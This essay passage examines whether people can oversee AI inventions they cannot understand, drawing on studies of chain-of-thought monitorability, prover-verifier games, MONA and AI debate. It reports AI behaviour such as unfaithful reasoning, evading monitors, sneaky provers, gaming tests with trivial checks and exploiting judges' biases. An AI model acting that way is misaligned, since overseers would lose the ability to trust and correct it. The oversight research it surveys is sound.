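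Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas in the proof. OpenAI denied this. If important ideas in the proof came from people, the proof is weaker evidence about how well humans can follow ideas that only a machine has had.

### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems and that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean version,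 which leaves readers to find the mistakes in the rest.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A wrong sign invalidated the argument in one and affected the other two. OpenAI revised 14 more to correct proofs, statements, assumptions or citations. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but expects some of the proofs without a Lean version to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

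Some of the claims are major, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, and a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* said that OpenAI's new advisory group of mathematicians had confirmed the breakthroughs. However, International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that the group had not endorsed them, and that mathematicians had not yet confirmed the most famous ones. A few weeks was not nearly long enough for people to read all 722 manuscripts closely, so the fact that only three were withdrawn is little evidence that the rest are correct.

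Those who have read some of them disagree about their quality. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI rubbish and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of their favourite problems. Michael Douglas of Harvard saw the release as the start of a new era for mathematics.

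None of this shows whether the manuscripts contain new ideas or only long chains of correct steps. A good test would be whether mathematicians can use a method from one of them to solve a different problem, as an engineer who understands an air conditioner can design a heat pump. The reactions published so far include no clear example. That isn't strong evidence against new ideas, since mathematicians often need years to absorb a difficult proof even when a human colleague wrote it and can answer questions.

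The quantity makes this harder. If a specialist needed a month to digest each of the 372 families, one person would need 31 years to get through the whole release. A hundred suitable specialists could finish in about four months, if they were willing. But on October 26 OpenAI announced three more major results. One is a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. OpenAI has not published the proof, and a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced it is correct before releasing it.

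## Whether the inventor's own explanation can replace the tracing

People who can't understand a proof, drug or radio chip that a machine created could ask the machine to explain it. Learning something from a good teacher usually takes far less work than discovering it, so an inventor that explained its designs well might spare people most of the tracing.

Suppose a scholar from 1550 visits a nuclear power plant every day for a year. He sees pumps, pipes and a large wheel turning in steam, and perhaps notices that nobody is burning anything, but he could still fail to work out where the heat comes from. With textbooks and patient teachers, he could probably explain it after about fifteen years. A neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases heat and more neutrons, and these split more nuclei. Physicists built the first reactor in 1942, so the discovery took almost 400 years and the work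 of thousands of people.

Today's children start out unable to read, as most people in 1550 were, and some still become nuclear engineers. A more serious difficulty than illiteracy is that people wrote the textbooks for other people, after generations of teachers had found out where students get stuck. An inventor 500 years ahead of us would have to write textbooks for a whole chain of new subjects. It might do this very well, but only if it tried. AlphaZero, for example, gave the grandmasters only its moves, and they had to supply the reasons.

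Hughes and colleagues think that to oversee a superhuman system, people must at least partly understand what it makes. One approach they suggest is building systems whose goal is to teach human observers.

### Three conditions

An explanation can replace tracing only if it is true of the device, complete enough for the purpose, and simple enough for people to follow. Even an honest inventor's explanation can fail any one of these conditions.

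The inventor may give a false explanation because it doesn't know how its device works or how it works itself. When Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, they found one path that estimated the size of the answer and another that computed its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the 1, as taught in school. Presumably it had learned to explain addition from human writing and had learned to add through a separate process.

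An explanation can also be true but leave out something that matters, even when nobody is hiding anything. In the 1930s an engineer could have correctly explained how a refrigerator using the new CFC gases worked, and well enough for anyone to repair or redesign it. The explanation would not have mentioned that the gases could destroy the ozone layer, because Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland didn't work that out until 1974. Whether an explanation is complete enough depends on what people need it for, and they may not know that in advance.

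Simplicity tends to conflict with the other two conditions. Suppose OpenAI's 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory is correct and leaves nothing out. A ten-page version would omit more than 99 per cent of it. Only someone who understood the whole proof could judge whether the missing pages mattered, so anyone else relying on the short version would have to trust whoever shortened it.

### A dishonest inventor

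Honest mistakes are easier to find than deliberate falsehoods because nobody has chosen where they fall. Suppose an explanation makes 1,000 claims, of which 50 are wrong by accident. Someone who checks 60 claims at random has a better than 95 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake. If a dishonest inventor makes one claim false and the other 999 true, the same check has only a 6 per cent chance of finding the false one. The inventor could also mislead people without making any false claims, by leaving out the one fact that would change their decision.

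Even so, an untrusted teacher can help. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites a result in learning theory that someone learning a rule from examples may need only about the square root of the usual number if she has help from an untrusted prover and checks its claims as she goes. Ignoring constant factors, that could mean 100 examples instead of 10,000.

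### Testing an explanation by intervention

Testing an explanation can likewise take much less time than finding one. At an hour per test, testing all 499,500 pairs of parts in the 1,000-part device described earlier would take about 250 years. If the inventor names 40 pairs whose parts back each other up and says there are no others, people can check those 40 in a week. They can then test 960 of the other pairs, chosen at random, and finish within half a year.

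The random tests are meant to catch what the explanation left out. If the explanation missed one pair in a hundred, or about 5,000 pairs, the testers would almost certainly find some of them. If it missed only five, they would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding any, and one unmentioned pair might be enough to cause a disaster.

These tests would also miss effects that need three parts at once, or conditions that nobody thought to vary. No test of a refrigerator in a kitchen would have revealed that its CFC coolant damages the ozone layer. Two explanations can also fit every test run so far but predict different results for the next one. Hooke's law, for example, passes any test in which the spring stretches only a little, but fails when the spring stretches too far. The most useful tests are therefore those whose results would be surprising if the explanation were false. In one such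 test, researchers used a circuit to predict that a model would make certain mistakes with brackets, and then found those mistakes.

People can test an AI system's account of its own decisions in much the same way. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes changing the factors given as decisive in a model's reasoning and checking whether its behaviour changes as the reasoning implies. If a model's stated reason for refusing a loan is the applicant's income, for example, testers can raise the income and change nothing else. If the model still refuses, its explanation was wrong or incomplete.

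### Training models to write solutions that people can check

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make a model's solutions easier to check. They first rewarded a model only for correct answers to school maths problems. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, became slower and less accurate as training went on.

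The researchers then trained two models against each other in rounds. A small model, the verifier, learned to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. A larger model, the prover, wrote solutions in one of two roles. It earned a reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in its helpful role and with incorrect solutions in its sneaky role. The next round's verifier also learned from these solutions, which made it harder to fool.

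Ideally, the helpful prover's solutions would all be correct and the verifier would accept them, while rejecting every incorrect solution from any prover of the same kind. The researchers call these properties completeness and soundness. (Completeness in this sense has nothing to do with how much an explanation covers.)

The contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although the prover had been trained only to convince a small model. They became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's solutions, but this second result came from a pilot study that the researchers say had design flaws.

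Training for legibility made the model less accurate. The helpful prover solved about 60 per cent of the problems, while the model trained only for correct answers solved about 80 per cent. Researchers call this loss the legibility tax.

The method also depended on the gap in computing power between the two models. It worked when the verifier was trained with a thousandth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out poor tuning, but they suspect that a verifier can be too limited to check the work. The gap between humans and a superintelligence might be far larger than any they tried.

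Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, nearly eliminated the legibility tax by splitting the work between two models. One solves the problem by any method, and the other rewrites the solution so that a verifier can check it. In their tests, the solver got 57.0 per cent of problems right, and 56.9 per cent of the translated solutions were right. A prover they trained by a method like the older one got 22.3 per cent. However, they used small models and didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

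This division of labour would suit a superintelligence, because it could invent things in its own way and explain them in ours. But Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it reaches the same final answer as the solver, which their translations did 99.8 per cent of the time. The translator could still reach that answer by a different route. This hardly matters for a maths problem, where any correct route will do, but an engineer needs to know how a particular machine works, not how another machine could do the same job.

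Both methods also require an answer key so that correct solutions can be rewarded, and researchers wouldn't have one for an invention that nobody understands. The training makes solutions easier to judge, which isn't the same as making them easier to understand. Kirchner and colleagues draw this distinction. People can check a legible solution even if it doesn't reflect the prover's reasoning, whereas an explanation of that reasoning has to describe it even when it is wrong.

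Understanding a drug doesn't usually require knowing what its inventor was thinking. But if the invention is another AI system, that system's own reasoning is part of how it works.

### Whether written reasoning reflects the computation

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend reading this reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They call this a new but imperfect opportunity for safety, and say that changes in how companies build models could destroy it.

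Reading it helps only if the text is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) puts this in causal terms. If P is the prompt, C the chain of thought and A the answer, the prompt should affect the answer by the path

P → C → A,

and not by a direct path from P to A. A direct path causes the same kind of trouble as a drug trial without a placebo. The chain of thought may look sensible and agree with the answer without having produced it.

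Researchers can look for a direct path by changing the reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists several such tests, including replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler or adding a mistake to it. If the answer stays the same with the filler, the model didn't need the content of the reasoning.

Other researchers add a cue to the prompt, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B, and check whether a model that switches to B mentions the remark. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) uses cues like this partly because a model's true internal reasoning may be too complex to determine. With a cue, the researchers at least know one thing that affected the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) reports that in earlier tests of this kind, models frequently followed a cue without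 mentioning it.

Du and colleagues themselves measured how much each step of a model's reasoning mattered. They stopped the reasoning before a step, let the model finish from there 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. Then they did the same after the step. If V is the proportion before the step and Q the proportion after it, the step's importance, or advantage, is

A = Q − V.

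In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that it might have made one in the coordinates of point A. The first remark had no effect. The second led the model to find a wrong sign and raised the proportion from about 0.52 to about 0.94, though the two remarks look equally important. Other language models trying to pick out the important steps from the text did better than a simple baseline but much worse than they could have done.

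A model may also do some of the work before it starts writing. When Du and colleagues switched on a small model's longer "thinking" mode, the share of responses that were already likely at the first step to end correctly rose from 24 to 61 per cent. Written reasoning can still be useful in such cases, but it may leave out much of why the model succeeded.

OpenAI's findings have become less reassuring. In March 2026, its *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model, said that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI based this largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found that Astra was otherwise less likely than Sol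 to break safety and security rules.

Fortune (2026) reported that Astra's design, which uses looped transformers, alarmed several safety experts. A looped transformer passes information through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more computation before it produces any text. The experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

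In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gave a more general reason for concern. Models that are better at predicting text can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and some kinds of training can give them more control over what they write. OpenAI calls these imperfect measures but concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

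This trend might be reversible. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) report that an extra stage of training improved monitorability in all three of the models they chose because the models' reasoning had become harder to monitor. The training rewards a model for reasoning that carries information about its output, so that a reader can better predict what the model will do.

Better prediction doesn't prove that the text describes the computation. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) compares a model's written reasoning with its internal activity as it writes. This seems the right kind of check for an invention that is itself an AI system, but it requires some of the tracing that the explanation was supposed to replace, even if machines do most of it.

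### Feeling convinced

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that people can recognise a good explanation by how it feels to read. The researchers ran 18,978 text conversations, most about British political issues, and asked people how far they agreed with a policy before and after. Leading debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points more than a chat about something else did, and AI systems moved them by about 13.

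The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from how much information they gave. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human message lengths and writing speeds, the systems made about 12 and were no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against them.

People could hardly tell which claims were accurate. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated with whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). Feeling that one had learned a lot was also associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

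The researchers had told the systems to persuade people about politics, not to teach them how a machine works. A machine's behavior can show that a reader is wrong in a way that a policy debate can't. Most of the effect had also faded by the follow-up five to ten months later. But an AI system that explains its own invention may be very persuasive even if the explanation is false, and its readers may sincerely report that they learned a lot.

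It would be better to test readers than to ask them whether they understand. After studying an explanation, they could predict the results of interventions it doesn't mention, and someone else could then carry out those interventions. Half the readers could unknowingly study a false but equally fluent explanation. If both groups felt equally sure but only one predicted well, people would know to judge understanding by the predictions rather than the feeling. Giving readers plenty of time would probably help too, as might having a second AI system argue against the explanation.

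### Programs that people can read but not explain

Without the inventor's help, even patient readers might fail to understand some programs. Cryptographers study program obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it gives the same outputs but its text helps a reader as little as possible.

A password checker, for example, can put whatever the user types through a function that is easy to compute but extremely hard to reverse, then open a lock if the result matches a stored number. Anyone can read every line of the program and trace every step for any password she tries, but she can't work out which password opens the lock. If there are 2¹²⁸ possible passwords, a computer testing a billion billion per second would need about 10 trillion years to try them all.

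In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that this can't be done perfectly for every program. For some programs, any working version reveals something that people couldn't learn just by running it. Cryptographers have since had more success with a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of equal length always give the same outputs, nobody with a realistic amount of computing power can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. For example, one program might sort a list by swapping neighbouring items, and the other by repeatedly splitting the list in half.

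In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to do this in general, provided that certain well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as they seem. The known methods are still far too slow for ordinary use.

An obfuscated program has a short explanation, unlike a computationally irreducible process, which has no shortcut for anyone. The program's author knows the explanation, but other people can't find it in any realistic amount of time. Egan's patient reader with a very large notebook would find it eventually, though perhaps not within the lifetime of the stars.

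The author's help can make the problem easy. If the author reveals the password, anyone can confirm it in a single try. But if the author adds that no other password works, no one can confirm that by trying the rest, because there are far too many. So people may be able to check immediately that an explanation is true but never that it is complete.

Most inventions are unlikely to be this hard to understand. Evolved chips and neural networks are tangled because nobody tidied them, rather than by design, and researchers have partly explained both. People could also insist on a readable version of a program and translate it into running code themselves, so they would know that the program they had studied was the one they were using.

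## Whether oversight needs understanding or only checking

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked. People might oversee a superintelligence in the same way, by checking what each invention does without knowing why it works. But someone who doesn't understand an invention may not know what to check. People could avoid this problem by refusing every invention they can't understand, but they would lose some of the best ones.

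### Why checking might fail

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster. One is that no output of such an AI is both powerful enough to save the world and simple enough for people to check before they use it. By saving the world he roughly meant preventing everyone else from building a dangerous AI. An invention affects people through a long series of events in a world they only partly know, so he thinks they can't tell by inspecting a blueprint whether its consequences will be good.

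People could reject any design they can't verify, but if Yudkowsky is right, the designs that remain would be too weak for the job. A check that took ten years would also be useless if a less careful company were a year behind. Wiener worried about this kind of delay.

Yudkowsky didn't prove his claim, and it covers only inventions powerful enough to determine humanity's future. The claim could be true even if people safely checked thousands of new drugs and radio chips.

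*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) makes a broader argument about institutions. Governments already hand some decisions to experts, such as central bankers, and hold them accountable by looking at what they are doing, making them justify it, and replacing them if necessary. These checks are fairly independent of one another. If a central bank is secretive about its reasoning, for example, legislators can still question its governor and appoint a new one.

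Rost then imagines governments giving a superintelligence a limited official role, such as monitoring a treaty. All three checks rely on overseers who can judge the expert's performance for themselves. If they can't, all three checks fail, because the overseers can't follow the records, assess a justification or tell when to replace the expert.

Better research tools would solve only part of this problem. Some American courts have used COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its developer kept the workings secret, but people could have understood them. Rost calls this opacity. Incomprehensibility is worse, because people could see all the reasoning and still be unable to follow it.

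The central bank example seems to support checking as much as understanding. Legislators don't need to follow the bank's economic models to see that prices rose by 8 per cent when the target was 2. They need a number they can measure themselves that reflects what they care about. Rost answers that a superintelligence might be the only one able to tell whether a number still reflects what people care about, and might also be able to influence the number. This is a good point, and it moves the difficulty from understanding the expert to choosing what to measure. Rost suggests limiting such a system to areas where people can judge the outcomes.

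If people adopted whatever an inventor gave them because they couldn't judge any of it, the inventor would have much the same power as an unaccountable official, even without holding public office.

### Why checking might be enough

The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied to Yudkowsky in 2022 that judging a piece of work is often easier than producing it. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes most people a while, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 is right.

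*What Success Might Look Like*, an essay about a future in which people stay in control of superintelligent AI, applies this idea to whole companies. Alice runs a laboratory whose research she can't understand. Each morning an AI assistant explains how the work will affect things she does understand, and she uses these explanations to make decisions. The essay compares her to a consumer, who can't make any of the products she buys but can often tell when one doesn't work. Where judging is harder than inventing, people would have to get involved and divide the problem differently until they could judge the parts that affect them.

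But consumers can't detect every fault. Someone who buys a tin of paint can see whether it covers the wall, but not whether it contains lead. She can safely buy paint she doesn't understand because other people understand it. Chemists know what lead does to children, and regulators test for it.

In the essay, other AI systems do most of this work. A human called Charlie regularly questions the AIs, but the essay concedes that he would never catch one that intended to deceive him, though another AI almost certainly would. So Alice's checks are enough only if most of the AIs are honest, and she can't establish that by looking at the products.

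### Being convinced without understanding

People can sometimes check a claim made by a far more capable mind without trusting that mind or understanding its reasons. Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. A standard example from the 1980s concerns two networks, which we can picture as railway maps.

Ann has two railway maps with no station names. They look different, but they might be the same network drawn in two ways. A superintelligence tells her that the networks really are different. Comparing them herself could take far too long if they have thousands of stations, so she does this instead:

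1. She secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the maps.
2. She redraws it with the stations in random places, keeping all the connections.
3. She shows the superintelligence the new drawing and asks which map it came from.

If the networks are different, the superintelligence can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the new drawing could equally well have come from either map, so even an infinitely clever mind can only guess, and will be right half the time. Ann repeats the test 20 times with a new coin toss each time. The chance that a false claim survives is

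(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576,

or less than one in a million.

Ann now has excellent evidence that the networks differ, but she doesn't know where. The superintelligence's greater ability doesn't help it cheat, because the answer depends on a coin toss it can't see, and the drawing contains no information about that toss.

The usual theory assumes that Ann never makes a mistake. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) consider a human checker who gets tired. Each extra round makes a false claim less likely to survive, but also gives her another chance to reject a true one by accident. Suppose she carries out each round correctly 95 per cent of the time, and any mistake leads her to reject the claim. A true claim then survives 20 rounds only 36 per cent of the time. With five rounds, a true claim survives 77 per cent of the time, but about one in 32 false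 claims also survives.

Smaller checks can help because people make fewer mistakes on them. Zhang and colleagues prove that a series of small checks can meet a reliability target that one large check with the same total effort can't. But they had to assume how demanding each check would be, and their simulations used only language models. In earlier experiments they describe, judges who each saw a single step of an argument found some of the bad arguments, but their combined verdicts were unreliable.

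Random checks also work much better for some claims than for others. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, an organiser checks a conference schedule for conflicts. If the schedule breaks only one of 100 requirements, each random check has a 1 in 100 chance of finding the problem, so she'd do better to go through all 100 in order. Ann's method is efficient because a false claim fails half of her tests, wherever the two maps might have differed. Computer scientists can rewrite a formal proof so that any error affects much of the text and a reader can find it by sampling a few places, but nobody knows how to do the same for a drug.

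### Why devices are harder to check

Ann's claim has an exact meaning, and the two maps contain everything relevant to it. Neither is true of the claim "This refrigerator is safe." The guarantees that Zhang and colleagues prove apply only to statements that are definitely true or false, and anyone using the method has to work out how often each check would catch a false statement.

To check a refrigerator, people first have to list what it must and must not do, and in the 1930s nobody would have listed damage to the ozone layer. They also need an accurate model of its surroundings. A computer can check a proof that a circuit meets its specification, but the proof covers a description of the circuit, not the physical circuit. Thompson's tone detector worked on a real chip but failed in simulation, and an invention that passes its tests in simulation could also fail in a kitchen.

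Testing an invention directly helps, but it can easily miss rare or delayed harms. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has a 74 per cent chance of including no such case. About 30,000 people would have to take the drug for a 95 per cent chance of at least one. A one-year trial also wouldn't reveal a harm that takes twenty years to appear.

Understanding an invention helps people decide what to check. Someone who knows that aspirin disables an enzyme platelets use in clotting will check for a bleeding risk before any patient bleeds. So even if the final decision depends on checking, people who understand nothing about an invention will probably choose worse checks.

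### Accepting only what people can follow

Besides refusing machines that don't divide into testable parts, people could train an AI system so that it has nothing to gain from plans they wouldn't approve in advance. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a way to do this, called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025).

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding its actions. Normally, each action gets credit for the rewards that follow it as well as its own. If r(t) is the reward at step t, training favours the action that leads to the largest expected value of

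r(t) + r(t + 1) + r(t + 2) + …,

often with later rewards counting for less. A system trained in this way can learn a long plan that nobody understands, because the final result rewards every step that led to it. If the reward is slightly wrong, the plan may also earn a high score without doing what people wanted.

With MONA, each action earns credit only for its immediate reward, I(t), and an overseer's approval, A(t):

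I(t) + A(t).

The approval reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be later on, and must not depend on what actually happens. The system can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned one reward for valid tests and another if the program passed them. If, for illustration, each reward is 1 point and the program passes demanding tests 60 per cent of the time, the model averages 1.6 points with demanding tests and 2 with trivial ones, which the program always passes. Ordinary training would therefore push the model toward trivial tests. With MONA, the program's later success adds nothing to the reward for writing the tests, so training would push the model toward demanding tests if the overseer gave them even slightly more approval.

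The real models behaved much like this. The model given ordinary training wrote tests that all had the same answer, which made them easy to pass. Its measured score rose, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured score but wrote much better programs.

MONA doesn't help when a single action is bad but looks good to the overseer. This matters a lot for inventions, because a system could give a complete blueprint in a single answer. Farquhar and colleagues also warn that MONA removes only one incentive to follow harmful plans, and a system could still follow them for other reasons.

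MONA's drawback is that the system won't learn excellent plans that its overseer can't understand. When AlphaGo made its famous 37th move against Lee Sedol, top players at first thought it was a mistake. An overseer grading that move beforehand would probably have given it a low score, so a Go program trained with MONA might never have learned to play it. Farquhar and colleagues accept this drawback for future systems whose mistakes could be catastrophic, but they didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because those could do only limited harm.

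Nobody knows how much we would lose, for inventions in general, by requiring that people can understand or check them. The loss was moderate for the maths solver, whose accuracy fell by 20 percentage points when researchers made its solutions easier to check, and larger for the gravitational-wave detector, which lost half its sensitivity when physicists simplified it. We would lose all the benefit of a cure that people could never have approved in advance.

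People can also learn to follow more than they could at first. Hughes and colleagues point out that people who studied AlphaGo's play won more often against it, but further training of AlphaGo kept producing strategies they hadn't seen. A rule that allows only comprehensible plans would therefore become less restrictive over time as long as people had new material to study, but they might have less of it if every system obeyed the rule.

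### Debate between AI systems

A person who can't find the flaw in an argument might still recognise it when someone points it out. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed training two equally capable AI systems to argue for opposite answers, with a person as the judge. Each system would have a reason to expose the other's mistakes. This method, called debate, is one form of scalable oversight, which aims to let people supervise AI systems whose work they couldn't judge alone.

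*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One AI writes a large change to a program, and a second AI replies that a certain function gives the wrong result for a certain input. The first defends the function step by step. The second disputes one step, which relies on someone else's software. The first quotes that software's manual, and the second answers that the manual describes a different version from the one in use. The judge then only has to look up a version number, and doesn't have to read the rest of the program.

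This can save a remarkable amount of reading. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how many binary digits of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose the dispute is about the output of a circuit with a million logic gates. The first debater writes down the output of every gate. The second either accepts the list or names one gate that is wrong. Naming one gate in a million takes 20 digits, and the judge then reads three more, the stated output of that gate and its two inputs. In general, a circuit with s gates requires at most

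log₂(s) + 3

digits. That comes to 23 for a million gates and only 33 for a billion.

The judge could reach the right verdict without knowing what the circuit is for. But the result assumes that both debaters have unlimited ability, so the honest one will always find any error.

### Flaws that nobody can find

An honest debater may know that a conclusion is false without knowing which step in an argument is wrong. A dishonest opponent can exploit this by breaking a simple question into many difficult ones. The dishonest debater may not know where the flaw is either. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that it arose in debate experiments.

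The 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues changes the rules to deal with this problem. One AI, the prover, divides its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only gives the probability that each claim is true, without having to find the false one. The prover must then pick a wrong probability and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither can locate a flaw, the estimator wins.

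Suppose a prover offers 200 claims, all of which must be true for a machine to be safe, and the estimator gives each a probability of 99 per cent. If the claims are independent, the chance that all 200 are true is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13.

The judge should therefore doubt that the machine is safe, although no single claim looks doubtful.

An honest prover with a correct argument of this kind would lose too, unless it could show that some of the estimates were too low. It needs what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a stable argument, in which small changes in the probabilities of the claims don't much affect the conclusion. If the machine were safe whenever at least 190 of the 200 claims held, it would be more than 99.99 per cent likely to be safe on the same estimates. Engineers get this stability from backups and overlapping tests. Long mathematical proofs lack it because one false step can invalidate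 them, but a program can check every step of a formal proof.

The method is cautious enough to reject true claims that have no stable argument. Inventions whose parts all depend delicately on one another might be especially hard to defend. An earlier version of the method's main theorem also defined stability incorrectly. Its first checkers missed the error, which three of the team later found and corrected.

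Debate can also cause trouble when the verdict is right. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a debater that can usually win in several ways and can choose among them for reasons of its own. For instance, an AI defending a bridge design might make only true statements, but choose ones that give the judge a poor opinion of a rival engineering firm. Holland and colleagues show in a mathematical model that slants in a debater's reports that are too slight to affect the verdict can still convey a good deal of unrelated information over many rounds. Checking for slants that persist across rounds reduces this, but takes more of the judge's time.

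### Experiments with debate

Real judges have biases and real debaters have limited ability. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on 507 people. The debates covered scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, with three turns each and at most 100 words per turn. Each person chose a statement before and after reading the debate. Other people talked to a single AI that argued for one of the statements. The study also tested language models as judges.

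| Judge and method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Individual people, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Individual people, single AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted voting | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

People improved with debate but not with a lone adviser. Random guessing would be right half the time, though, so an accuracy of 57.6 per cent is a poor basis for approving a drug. The researchers had arranged for about half the people to start with a false general belief about the subject, which partly explains their poor initial results. Claude Sonnet 4's decline could be due to chance, but in most settings the language models didn't improve nearly as much as people did.

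*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, a 2025 study of claims about COVID-19, also found that people judged more accurately after a debate than after talking to a single adviser. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that AI debaters were most persuasive when they defended what they believed. This finding supports an assumption behind debate, that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

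However, an AI could win a debate by exploiting the judge's biases. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examined judges' written reasons in 196 cases where one debater had used an argument designed to exploit such biases. The judges sided with that debater in 121 cases (62 per cent). Judges who relied on physical evidence tended to be more accurate, though the sample was small.

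Whether the judge checks an objection or just summarises it seems to matter a great deal. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one AI solved programming or logic problems, a second criticised the solution, and a weaker AI judged whether it was correct. Debate clearly helped in three of the five combinations of models, mainly because the judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. It made no difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at spotting mistakes and the judge summarised its objections as testimony instead of checking them.

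Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first objection, and further rounds added nothing measurable. This suggests that debate works largely by showing the judge where to check. A superintelligent critic would easily be better than a human judge at finding mistakes, but it is unclear whether people could check what it pointed out. In these experiments, a computer could determine who was right by running the program or comparing the answer with a hidden solution.

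Debate may be more useful in training than in single decisions. When one AI rewards another for good answers, the second often learns to give answers that earn rewards but are wrong. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that this made accuracy collapse in ordinary training of this kind, and that training the models through debate prevented the collapse. Accuracy still levelled off below what training with known correct answers could reach, and researchers don't yet know whether the benefit extends to problems that have no answer key.

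### When there is too much to check

Checking takes time even when people know how to do it. If AI systems rewrote a 500,000-line program in two weeks, a careful reviewer reading 300 lines an hour (an assumed rate) would need 1,667 hours, or about ten months of full-time work, to read it once. Finishing in the same two weeks would take 21 reviewers. None of them would have read the whole program, so they could miss faults that involve two distant parts of it.

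*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes what one software company did under this kind of pressure. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of changes they made to the company's programs. Engineers normally submit each change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it is added. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90 per cent of them as written by AI.

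The number of changes roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that received automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. People also reviewed less thoroughly. They commented on about 21 per cent of changes, down from about 39 per cent, and still approved about half without comment.

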